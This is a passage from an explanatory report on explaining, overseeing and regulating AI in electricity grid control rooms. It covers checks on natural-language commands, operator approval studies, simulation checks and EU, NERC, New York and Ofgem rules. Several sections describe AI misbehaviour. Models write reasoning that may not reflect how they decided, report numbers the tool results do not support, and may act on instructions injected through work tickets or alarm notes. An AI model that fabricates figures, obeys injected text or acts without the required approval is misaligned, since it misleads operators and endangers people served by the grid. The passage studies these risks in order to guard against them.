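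Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot solve the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found this, along with later work showing that a model may keep writing out steps long after it has settled on an answer. A long comparison of outages may or may not, therefore, have contributed to the answer. The log of tool calls is better evidence of what the model did. If an answer describes a comparison of three outages and the log contains only one, the description is false. But the log cannot show why the model chose one of two plans after simulating both.

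An engineer can test a stated reason by changing the question. In the example with line 2-3, the engineer would remove the operator's guess and ask again several times, because the model can give different answers to the same question. If the model then gives a different outage, the guess probably influenced the original answer. This test takes time, so it suits validation before installation better than a live overload, and it covers only the influences that the engineer thinks to test.

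The problem is most serious when the language model chooses the actions itself, as Ravichandran's agents did, because there is no separate record of its reasons to check its explanation against.

### Language models that describe another controller

When a neural network makes the decision, the language model can describe only what other software passes to it. Some systems, such as *XRL-LLM*, pass it Shapley scores. Meng and colleagues cite building-control research in which language models explain feature-attribution results. They write that the accuracy of such explanations still needs separate evaluation.

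The earlier load-shedding example shows what can go wrong. The controller's score rose from 0.10 to 0.90, and the Shapley values were 0.50 for low voltage and 0.30 for line loading. Suppose a language model turns them into this text: "Low voltage accounted for half of the decision and had overloaded the line. Restoring the voltage would have kept the district supplied." The text names the right two inputs in the right order, but it adds three errors:

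- Voltage accounted for 0.50 of a total rise of 0.80, which is 62.5%, not half.
- The scores do not show that the low voltage caused the overload. They measure each input's effect on the controller, not the inputs' effects on each other.
- The scores do not show whether a higher voltage would have prevented the cut.

Software can check that the text mentions only inputs with scores, ranks them correctly and gives the right direction for each effect. A simple comparison of numbers would miss the first error, because "half" matches the 0.50 in the data. Having software calculate the percentages and insert them into fixed sentences is safer. This also prevents the model from adding invented causes, but the text is stiff and users cannot get answers to follow-up questions.

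A summary that matches the scores perfectly still repeats their errors. In 35% of *XRL-LLM*'s simulation checks, changing a voltage did not change the controller's action, yet an accurate summary of the scores would have directed the operator to that voltage. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline and sampling method, which fluent text can hide and an operator prone to automation bias is unlikely to ask about.

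If the interface has no scores or records from the controller, it should describe only the effect of an action and decline to explain why the controller took it. For example, the solver can confirm that the shift lowers the flow on line 1-3 to 50 megawatts, but no power-flow calculation can support the claim that the controller made the shift to relieve that line.

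## Approving and checking orders given in natural language

A language-model interface that can send commands to equipment needs safeguards against misunderstood requests. The evidence on these safeguards comes from simulated grids, office software and the rules human operators follow when giving each other spoken orders.

### From a sentence to a command

Suppose the operator of the three-bus grid types, "At six, move 30 from bus 1 to bus 2 if line 1-3 is still over its limit." Grid software cannot execute a sentence, so the language model has to turn it into a command with fixed fields. Several of these fields could plausibly be filled in more than one way.

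| Field | Probable meaning | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The generators at buses 1 and 2 | The loads at buses 1 and 2 |
| Amount | 30 megawatts | 30% of the present output |
| Time | 18:00 today | 06:00 tomorrow |
| Condition | Loading above 1 at 18:00 | Loading above 1 now |

Every combination gives a valid command, but the results differ. If the model reads "30" as a percentage, it moves 27 megawatts instead of 30. Line 1-3 then stays overloaded, carrying 51 megawatts against a limit of 50. If the model drops the condition, the company pays for redispatch on an evening when the line has spare capacity.

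Equipment names cause similar trouble when the operator uses a substation's name and the grid model uses a number. A company can keep a list that links names to devices, and have the software prompt the operator to choose when a name matches more than one device.

Ordinary software can check the form of a command. In *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025), a language model converts a written description into parameters of fixed types, and a program checks their ranges and consistency, such as whether a generator's minimum output exceeds its maximum. If a check fails, the program sends the model repair instructions. Such checks would catch a request for bus 7 on a three-bus grid, but not a misreading of "six".

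When a required field is empty, the software should ask rather than guess. Shamseldein tested this with 15 requests for connection studies that left out the bus, the number of megawatts or the type of plant. The system at first handled only two correctly, and one of its known faults was starting a study with assumed values. After Shamseldein added a fixed rule to ask for any missing field, it handled all 15 correctly. But a system can also ask too much. With the older model GPT-4o, it kept asking for confirmation of eight complete requests and never ran a study.

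A language model can also mistake data for an instruction, because it receives the operator's request, retrieved documents and tool results together as text. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists equipment descriptions, work tickets and alarm notes among the texts that can mix with trusted instructions. If an operator asks for a summary of an old work order that includes the words "open line 1-2", the model might propose opening the line now. Someone could also use such text to manipulate the model, so safety should not depend on the model's ability to tell data from instructions.

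### Reading an order back

Human operators guard against misunderstandings with three-part communication. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, sets out the procedure in NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, the standard known as COM-002-4. It works as follows for a spoken instruction between two people:

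1. The issuer gives the instruction.
2. The receiver repeats it, not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
3. The issuer confirms a correct repetition or corrects a wrong one by giving the instruction again. If the receiver does not respond or does not understand, the issuer has to take some other action.

Grid companies must also specify which instructions need to include a time, what format the time takes, and what to call the equipment where transmission networks meet. They must train operators before those operators issue instructions, and check at least once a year whether people follow the protocols and whether the protocols work. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard in 2015, and FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards* lists three-part communication as one of the ways the standard will improve reliability.

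The method can reveal errors that neither person was looking for. ACP's *Three Way Communication* (2023), a safety leaflet from the American clean-power industry, describes two workers who found a mislabelled circuit when they used the method while reviewing a high-voltage switching plan. Operators do not always use it under pressure. According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, during a series of outages in Michigan in June 2010, staff at American Electric Power twice left out the required exchange while discussing how to relieve an overloaded transmission path.

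COM-002-4 requires read-back only between people, so it does not cover a request typed to software, but the same check can be used there. Ordinary software should generate the read-back from the prepared command, because a language model may repeat the operator's sentence perfectly even when the command it has prepared is different. For example, the read-back could be: "Today at 18:00, generator 1 from 90 to 60 MW and generator 2 from 0 to 30 MW, only if line 1-3 carries more than 50 MW at that time." An operator who meant six in the morning can see the error at once.

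SnoPUD's *Communications*, the switching rules of a utility in Washington State, has the system operator speak directly to the person who operates the switch. Using a language model to interpret orders between them makes it more important to read each order back.

However, a read-back confirms only that the receiver understood the order, not that the order is right. EEA (2024), the association of electricity engineers in New Zealand, reports a near miss in which five people had checked and signed a switching plan that left out the step of opening an earth switch. An earth switch connects a line to the ground to protect the people working on it. The control centre told a field worker to close another switch to restore the line, but the worker saw that the earth switch was still closed and stopped the job. A perfect read-back would have repeated the faulty order. With remote switching, there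 may be nobody at the equipment to notice such an error, so software has to compare the order with the state of the grid.

### Rules that the language model cannot bypass

The most detailed test of such controls for a transmission control room is from September 2026. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, placed a layer of ordinary software between a language model and the tools of a simulated Greek transmission grid. The grid model has 35 buses and 46 lines and uses historical measurements of the real system. The layer enforces four rules:

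1. The model can use only nine approved tools, and the layer rejects invalid arguments, such as impossible dates, before a tool runs.
2. The model can make at most five tool calls per request.
3. A tool with side effects runs only after the operator confirms it in a separate prompt. Each request for approval is valid once, for that tool with exactly those arguments, and expires after five minutes by default.
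4. Every number in the answer must come from the tools' results or the checked arguments of the request.

To enforce the fourth rule, the layer gives each result a label such as F1. The model writes "the highest loading is F1", and the layer replaces the label with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer shows a standard summary of the results instead of the model's text.

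Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including power-flow simulations, malformed requests, grid software failures and questions about past measurements. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small model that a company can run on its own computers. The system succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs, and no run broke a rule.

They then compared three versions of the system over 354 runs each. In the table, functional tasks are those that require an answer from the grid data or a simulation.

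| | Model with the layer | Same model without the layer | Layer with a rule-based router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a tool executed without the required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Answers in which the results supported every number | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Correct tool and arguments on functional tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Success on functional tasks | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

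The first row is unsurprising, because without the layer a tool runs as soon as the model calls it. Without the layer, the model still chose the right tool almost every time, but in 94 of its 98 failures on functional tasks it reported numbers that the results did not support.

The fall from 92.5% to 47.3% has no single cause, since removing the layer took away the number labels, the summaries of results and the other controls together. In a separate test on numerical tasks, Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the summaries and the check on numbers, and success fell from 90.2% to 80.3%.

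The rule-based router picks a tool by matching words in the request and uses no language model. It failed all 12 functional tasks that needed several steps and confused wind with solar power in two others, but it answered correctly whenever it picked the right tool. A control room that needs only a fixed set of simple queries could therefore do without a language model.

The four rules also held in 1,416 runs with four different models, whose overall success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. This shows that the software enforced its rules as designed whichever model sent the commands, but not that the models would follow the rules on their own. The tasks had only 87 distinct wordings, far fewer than operators would use. The checks took about 12 to 16 milliseconds of a request that lasts around two seconds.

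A run that follows every rule can still mislead the operator. In 11 of the 590 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or arguments for a functional task. Five of these runs used the wrong data, such as a generation forecast instead of a demand forecast, and three simulated the hour before or after the one requested. The answers list the tool and its arguments, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake.

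In three other runs, the model generated a request to simulate the loss of one line when the task called for two. An operator who approved the request without reading it closely might conclude that losing both lines was safe.

The study cannot show how often this would happen, because the test program approved the proposals automatically in place of an operator. It also did not test the approval of switching, because the three tools that needed approval ran an outage simulation and two kinds of forecast, and none could operate equipment. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study that will test, among other things, whether operators notice answers based on the wrong data.

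### How carefully people approve

Evidence on human approval comes from outside the energy sector. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions, such as sending a file, that an AI agent proposed in office tasks. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

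| Information in the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Command, user's original instructions and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, though the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Grid operators have more expertise in their field than these volunteers, who were recruited through social media. But unsafe requests would also be much rarer in a control room than in this study, where they made up half of the total, and that makes it harder to stay alert for them.

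Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but has filled it with data the user wanted to keep private. Switching can create the same problem. On the three-bus grid, the prompt "Open line 2-3?" looks the same whether line 1-3 is in service or the assistant has already opened it. In the second case, opening line 2-3 cuts off the town. A better prompt would be "Opening line 2-3 will cut off the town, because line 1-3 is already open."

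Too many approval prompts can defeat the purpose of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents that work with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and some users do this because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. A grid company can reduce the number of prompts by letting studies run without approval and requiring it only when a command would change the grid or send information outside the control room. Under this rule, an outage simulation like the one in the Greek study would not normally need approval.

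Companies can also test whether approval works in daily use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject proposals. If reviewers approve everything, the system is more autonomous than company policy states. The paper also recommends inserting test proposals with a serious error, which the software blocks before they take effect. In a control room, a test proposal might name the wrong one of two parallel lines.

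### Simulating an action before it runs

An operator cannot work out the flows on a large grid while reading an approval prompt, so software has to simulate the action first. Rafy tested such a check on a 14-bus grid. For each command, a program computes the resulting flows and checks for overloaded lines, disconnected parts of the grid, generators outside their limits and excessive load shedding. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command, lists the limits the command would violate and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

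In 500 trials, the test produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check alone let all of them through, while the simulation blocked every one. The commands came from a random generator with a preset share of unsafe actions, so the test does not show how often a language model would propose an unsafe command. The perfect score is also weak evidence of how the simulation check would perform on a real grid, because Rafy used the same grid model to label the commands and to check them.

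Further trials tested the check with inaccurate data. When the actual demand at each bus differed from the model by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the lines' true limits were 20% lower than in the model, it accepted 30.09%. If line 1-3 on the three-bus grid had a true limit 20% lower, it could carry only 40 megawatts instead of 50. The check would still approve the 30-megawatt shift, which would bring the line to a loading of 1.25. The software could require a predicted loading of at most 0.8, but this would also block actions that are safe when the data are correct.

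How much a check can catch depends on what it simulates.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Missing values, unknown equipment | A valid command for the wrong line |
| Written operating rules | Forbidden sequences and combinations | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Linear power flow | Overloads, disconnected areas | Voltage problems |
| Full (AC) power flow | Overloads and voltage problems | Unstable behaviour before the grid settles |
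| Power flow for each possible outage | Lack of N-1 security | Unstable behaviour after an outage |
| Dynamic simulation | Loss of stability after a fault | Faults and equipment behaviour outside the model |

A language model's plan can pass basic checks and still fail in simulation. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, had GPT-4.1 mini choose up to three lines to open on a 118-bus grid after a utility had shut down other lines to prevent wildfires. Their software checks that each plan is correctly formatted, uses only available lines and stays within the three-line limit, then simulates the result. Without special training, the AC calculation failed for the model's plans in half of the scenarios. Training the model on solutions from conventional optimisation reduced this to less than 10%. A failed calculation leaves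 the operator with no evidence that the plan would work, though it does not prove that the grid would collapse.

A strict check can also block a useful action. The 30-megawatt shift relieves line 1-3, but the grid is not N-1 secure before or after it. A rule that accepts only N-1 secure states would reject the shift and leave the line overloaded. When Shamseldein's system checks single outages, by default it rejects a proposed connection only if the connection causes new failures. A similar rule for control actions would allow the shift.

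Simulation takes longer than a rule check, which limits how often a language model can revise a rejected plan. For process plants, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* telling the model which limit its plan would violate, by how much and on which device, so that it needs fewer attempts. If the attempts run out, a conventional safety procedure takes over. For slow actions, they add monitoring that compares the plant's behaviour with the prediction while the action is under way. This matters for grids too, because reclosing a switch on a real grid does not undo a blackout, even though Zhang and colleagues' Grid-Agent can undo a bad plan in its copy of the grid.

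No simulation can detect that the software misunderstood the operator. If the operator wants the shift tonight and the software writes a command for tomorrow morning, that command may pass every check of its effects, and only the read-back would reveal the mistake. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), which describes a language-model system for distribution grids, therefore requires the grid software to verify, and the operator on duty to inspect, any operation on critical equipment before it is carried out.

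The grid can also change while a command waits for approval. In the Greek system, the operator has up to five minutes by default to approve a proposal, and a line can trip in that time. The software should therefore repeat the simulation with current measurements just before sending the command, and ask the operator again if the result has changed.

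## What law and official guidance require

How much a grid company has to explain or record about its AI depends on where it operates. The European Union's binding rules for high-risk AI will cover some grid controllers from December 2027. North America's mandatory reliability standards cover operators and their computer systems, so they affect AI indirectly, but official guidance on AI in control rooms is not mandatory. New York and Arizona have started by ordering utilities to report which AI they use.

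A rule can require reasons for a single decision, documentation of the whole system, or human oversight. A company can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a complete manual for a load-shedding controller would not explain why a hospital lost power one evening.

### When the EU AI Act treats grid software as high-risk

Most duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III lists systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, so grid software is high-risk under this point only if it is intended as a safety component.

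The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation that amended the act in July 2026, changed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table applies this definition to typical grid software, but its classifications are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

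| Software | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency load shedding | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent a wider collapse |
| Automatic relief of overloaded lines | High-risk | A wrong switching action can start a cascade |
| Advice on tomorrow's switching | Uncertain | An error does harm only if the operator and the solver also miss it |
| Battery control that lowers an office's bill | Not high-risk | It only saves money, if separate devices keep the battery safe |
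| Search in operating manuals | Usually not high-risk | It assists users, but a wrong answer about earthing a line could endanger a worker |

Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory preamble, casts some doubt on the second row. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include water pressure monitoring. A company could argue that a controller which redirects power all day is part of the grid's normal operation and therefore not a safety component. This argument looks weak for a controller that can cause a blackout, because the amended definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a recital cannot override an article.

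Article 6(3) can also exempt advisory tools from the high-risk category. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. The provider must document this judgement before the system goes into use. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, which includes a grid company that builds a controller for its own use.

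A general chat assistant built on a language model is not a safety component when a model company sells it. If a grid company gives it a high-risk purpose, such as choosing which districts to cut off in an emergency, Article 25 makes the grid company the provider, with the duties that follow. As amended by the European Union, the article requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a single sentence in the terms of use could leave the grid company without the information it needs.

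A grid company that builds its own high-risk system on a supplied model is in a better position, because it and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even under an open licence.

### Logs, information and oversight in the EU

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13 and 14, which contain the act's main duties on records, information and human control.

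Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system and monitor it in use. Article 12 does not require the system to record the reasons for its outputs. Other articles require providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a blackout investigation or a market dispute, so a grid company has reason to keep them longer.

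Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures, and that explain how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The act does not specify an explanation method or how accurate an explanation must be.

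Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
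- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Stopping an AI grid controller safely takes some design work, because shutting it down during an overload doesn't remove the overload or reverse the switching it has already done. A safe stop therefore means handing control of the grid to conventional automation or to an operator who has time to act.

None of these three articles gives customers a right to an explanation. Article 86 gives people that right for certain decisions based on high-risk AI, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the article expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. A household could ask for an explanation if a supplier refused it a contract because an AI system rated its creditworthiness as poor,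 since credit scoring is in point 5. Article 86 would not give the household that right if a load-shedding controller cut off its power.

The act is lighter on critical infrastructure in other ways too. Unlike some other deployers of high-risk AI, deployers of these systems do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Providers check their own compliance, with no outside assessor. National authorities will supervise them, because the European Union excluded point 2 systems from the exclusive powers of its AI Office, even when one company develops both a system and its underlying model.

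A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident, and the provider has to report it within two days of learning of it. That leaves little time to work out whether a neural controller caused a blackout, unless the provider already has good records.

### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed them. They will now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, as *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms. AI built into products under EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the European Parliament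 supported a delay so that guidance and technical standards would be ready first.

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate final deadline. Learned controllers could lose the exemption, because companies will probably retrain them whenever the grid changes. Retraining the same neural network on a new grid model might not count as a significant design change, but adding new kinds of action more plausibly would. A company that relies on the exemption would need a record of each version to show that it still applies.

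### North American standards and NERC's advice

NERC's mandatory standards for the North American grid regulate tasks and equipment that may come to involve AI, rather than AI itself. For example, PER-003 requires certified system operators in the control-room positions responsible for real-time reliability. Software cannot hold the certificate, so a company cannot simply replace these operators with an AI controller.

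TOP-010, a standard on monitoring and analysis, comes closest to requiring explainability. Transmission operators must assess the present state of the grid and possible failures at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires them to have criteria for the quality of the analysis behind this assessment, a way to show that quality to the system operator, and a procedure for dealing with problems. If a neural network replaced part of the analysis, the transmission operator would have to show the system operator whether the network's results were good enough to use, but not why it produced them.

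NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards for cybersecurity cover a device, including its software and data, if its loss or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that can disconnect power lines would normally meet this test. A tool that only drafts plans for the next day might not, although other CIP rules could still apply if it shares a network with control equipment.

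For the more important systems, the standards require companies to control access, authorise and document software changes, and log security events such as logins and detected malware. These records could show who installed a new version of a controller, but would not show which measurements the controller received or which alternatives it rejected.

*AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, points out that the CIP standards were not written for AI that learns by itself or changes often. An engineer can list the software installed on a computer and see when the list changes, but retraining a learned controller can replace all the numbers that determine its behaviour while leaving the program, and so the list, unchanged. A careful company would treat the new numbers as a new version and test it, but it would be safer if the standards explicitly required this.

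NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is non-binding. It recommends that the human operator have the final input, and it also gives advice on human factors, meaning how people's abilities and habits affect their work with a system. Giving the operator the final input suits decisions that take minutes, but not control within seconds, and it protects the grid only if the operator has the time and information to disagree.

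Newer federal documents that mention AI mostly concern its electricity use. Utility Dive (2026) describes a FERC order of 18 June 2026 on transmission for large flexible consumers, and NERC guidelines from the same year on the risks of such consumers. Both matter for data centres, but neither sets rules for AI that controls a grid. An industry commentary, EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), predicts that federal agreement on AI in grid operations will take years and that state regulators will move first.

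### International advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, government agencies from seven countries published the most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, led the writing, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any legal duty.

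The agencies' guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people and property, so the advice would count against letting a language model decide whether a line is safe to touch. It does not rule out using language models to summarise documents or start a study. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in a company's business systems, on data exported from the control network.

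For AI in general, the agencies advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop. Where AI changes control settings, they suggest safety thresholds or independent sensors that trigger human intervention. They also advise companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Preferably, data should flow out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. A language-model interface could then answer questions from a recent copy of the grid state without being able to operate a circuit breaker.

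CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish explainability, which concerns why an AI system made a specific decision, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system works. They recommend that operators ask for clear documentation of the decision process along with the output, and that companies explore interpretable models where possible. They say it is an open question whether explanation tools designed for AI developers are adequate for operational technology, and the trials with grid operators have not settled it.

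The agencies also want operators to know how often an AI system is wrong, and to compare its false alarm rate with the rate of real faults. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 hours, and an AI system detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 2% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours, it will produce about one true alarm and 20 false ones. An operator who knows only the 99% figure would trust each alarm far too much, and fluent explanations of the false alarms would increase that misplaced trust.

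Under the official guidance, companies should log inputs, outputs and times, and give the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, if an assistant sends a command under an operator's login, an auditor might conclude that the operator chose it.

### New York and Arizona ask for inventories

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and disclose their policies, procedures and protocols, according to Utility Dive, which quotes the order. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and state which kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first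 filings were due within 60 days, or by about mid-November.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition is much broader than the EU's "safety component", since it covers a customer-service chatbot as well as a controller that disconnects power lines. That breadth suits a first inventory, because the commission found that the extent of AI use in New York's utilities "remains unclear". The uses it already knew about include predicting outages, finding spare capacity for large new customers and analysing drone images of vegetation, none of which directly controls the grid.

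The commission listed invented answers, bias, lack of transparency and cyberattacks among the risks. But a utility could report in an inventory that it uses a neural network for voltage control, and describe its approval policy, without being able to explain any particular action the network takes.

Arizona began a similar inquiry in March 2026. EEPower reports that the state's Corporation Commission told regulated electricity, gas and larger water utilities to describe how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment procurement, and scheduled a workshop to discuss the answers. Both states are still collecting facts, so neither has decided what counts as an adequate explanation.

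### Ofgem's guidance in Britain

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance sets out good practice and adds no new rules, but companies must still meet their licence conditions and existing law when they use AI. It covers safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and Ofgem expects companies to match their precautions to the risk. A controller that can cut power to a district would therefore need much stronger evidence and oversight than a tool that sorts emails.

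Ofgem's AI guidance fits the British government's general principles for AI, which include appropriate transparency and explainability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. Neither the guidance nor the principles give customers a specific right to know why a controller acted as it did. A generator owner who wants to know why the system operator skipped a cheaper offer would learn more from the operator's published balancing data than from the guidance.

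### Methods that could meet each demand

| Text | Status | What it mainly asks for | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from December 2027 | Records of events | An audit trail |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from December 2027 | System documentation | Closed-loop tests, attribution over many decisions, or a readable tree as the controller |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 | Oversight | Simulated alternatives, known failure conditions and a tested way to take over |
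| NERC standards | Binding | Oversight by certified operators, records of software changes | Solver checks and version records |
| NERC white paper | Advice | Oversight | Several simulated options from which the operator chooses |
| December 2025 joint guidance | Advice | Oversight, documentation and, where possible, reasons for single decisions | Interpretable models, or post-hoc explanations tested for faithfulness |
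| New York order | Binding | System documentation | An inventory with validation results |
| Ofgem guidance | Advice | Documentation and oversight in proportion to risk | Stronger tests and controls for riskier systems |

It is hard to tell what Articles 13 and 14 of the EU act mean by interpreting an output. Suppose a neural controller recommends splitting substation 4, and a power-flow solver shows that the split would relieve line 7 without overloading line 9. On a narrow reading, the operator can interpret this output because the recommendation and its effects are clear. On a broader reading, the operator also needs to know why the network recommended the split, in case it responded to a faulty sensor or a coincidence in its training data.

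The narrow reading is easier to meet and suits a control room with ten minutes to act better. The broader reading matters more during validation, when engineers have time to run the controller on altered states. A cautious provider could satisfy both by giving operators simulated consequences and engineers an analysis of the controller's behaviour, though the act does not clearly require that analysis.

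None of the binding texts requires a company to measure whether an explanation is faithful. NIST's principles include explanation accuracy, but they are voluntary. A provider could therefore attach a distilled decision tree to a neural controller and present it as an aid to interpretation, even if the tree often disagreed with the controller. Article 13's duty to state the system's limitations gives an authority some grounds to object, but a rule requiring the provider to report how often the two agree, especially in states close to an overload, would be clearer.

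A reason written by a language model is even weaker evidence, although it would look like the documentation of the decision process that the joint guidance recommends. The log of tool calls would be more useful to an auditor.

### The dispute over stricter duties

Supporters of stricter duties can point out that New York's commission did not know how much AI its utilities were using. Customers depend on regulators to check how their grid is run because they cannot switch to another one. EEPower argues above all for two duties. One is human authority over any action that changes the state of the grid, which would stop an AI system from exceeding its authority. The other is a complete, tamper-proof audit trail, which would let people find out what happened afterwards.

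Errors are less tolerable in grid operations than in most uses of AI. A commentary in RTO Insider argues that a system that advises operators correctly nine times out of ten is an unacceptable risk during switching or storm repairs. It also warns that treating all AI as one technology could lead regulators to restrict the wrong tools while utilities install unstable ones.

Most arguments against stricter duties come from industry commentary, since the large New York utilities have said little publicly. National Grid told The News International that it would provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and compliance.

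A full description of a controller could help an attacker or a competitor. EEPower proposes that regulators receive the system's purpose, decision authority, performance record and audit trail, but not its architecture or training data. This information would be enough to check most single decisions, but an independent engineer searching for faults that have not yet appeared would need to run the controller on new states. Confidential access to a working copy would allow such tests without publishing the model.

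Another objection is that detailed rules quickly become outdated, because AI changes within months while rulemaking takes years. EEPower warns that rules tied to today's technology will become empty routine. This is a good reason not to prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method by law. The objection applies much less to a duty to keep logs, because a record of inputs, versions and actions remains useful whichever model a company installs.

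Extra duties could also delay useful tools. Power Magazine reports that some utilities already take years to vet new technology and begin with lower-risk uses such as billing and forecasting. During a delay, operators of a congested grid may keep paying for redispatch that better switching would avoid. This objection is stronger for tools that advise on the next day's plan, which people can check with a solver, than for controllers that act on their own.

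US regulators usually let utilities earn a return on equipment they own, but not on running costs. EEPower argues that this encourages utilities to run AI on their own computers even when a cloud service would serve customers better. It suggests treating the cost of installing AI as an investment, and the cost of retraining and monitoring it as maintenance. If a commission didn't let utilities recover the cost of monitoring, utilities would have a financial reason to monitor as little as the rules allow.

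A law that required human approval before every action could lead people to approve actions without much scrutiny, as the office experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests, and it would be too slow for frequency control. EEPower's version would not require approval each time, because an action could follow either from a human decision or from a protocol that people have approved in advance. Regulators would then examine which lines the protocol lets the controller switch, under what conditions, and when the controller must stop.

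## Reconstructing an AI decision for an audit

Explanation methods can help an auditor find out why a controller recommended a switching action, but only if the grid company saved the right data at the time. No grid operator seems to have published an audit of a learned controller on a real transmission grid, so investigations of ordinary grid disturbances are the best guide to the evidence an audit needs.

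### How investigators reconstructed the Iberian blackout

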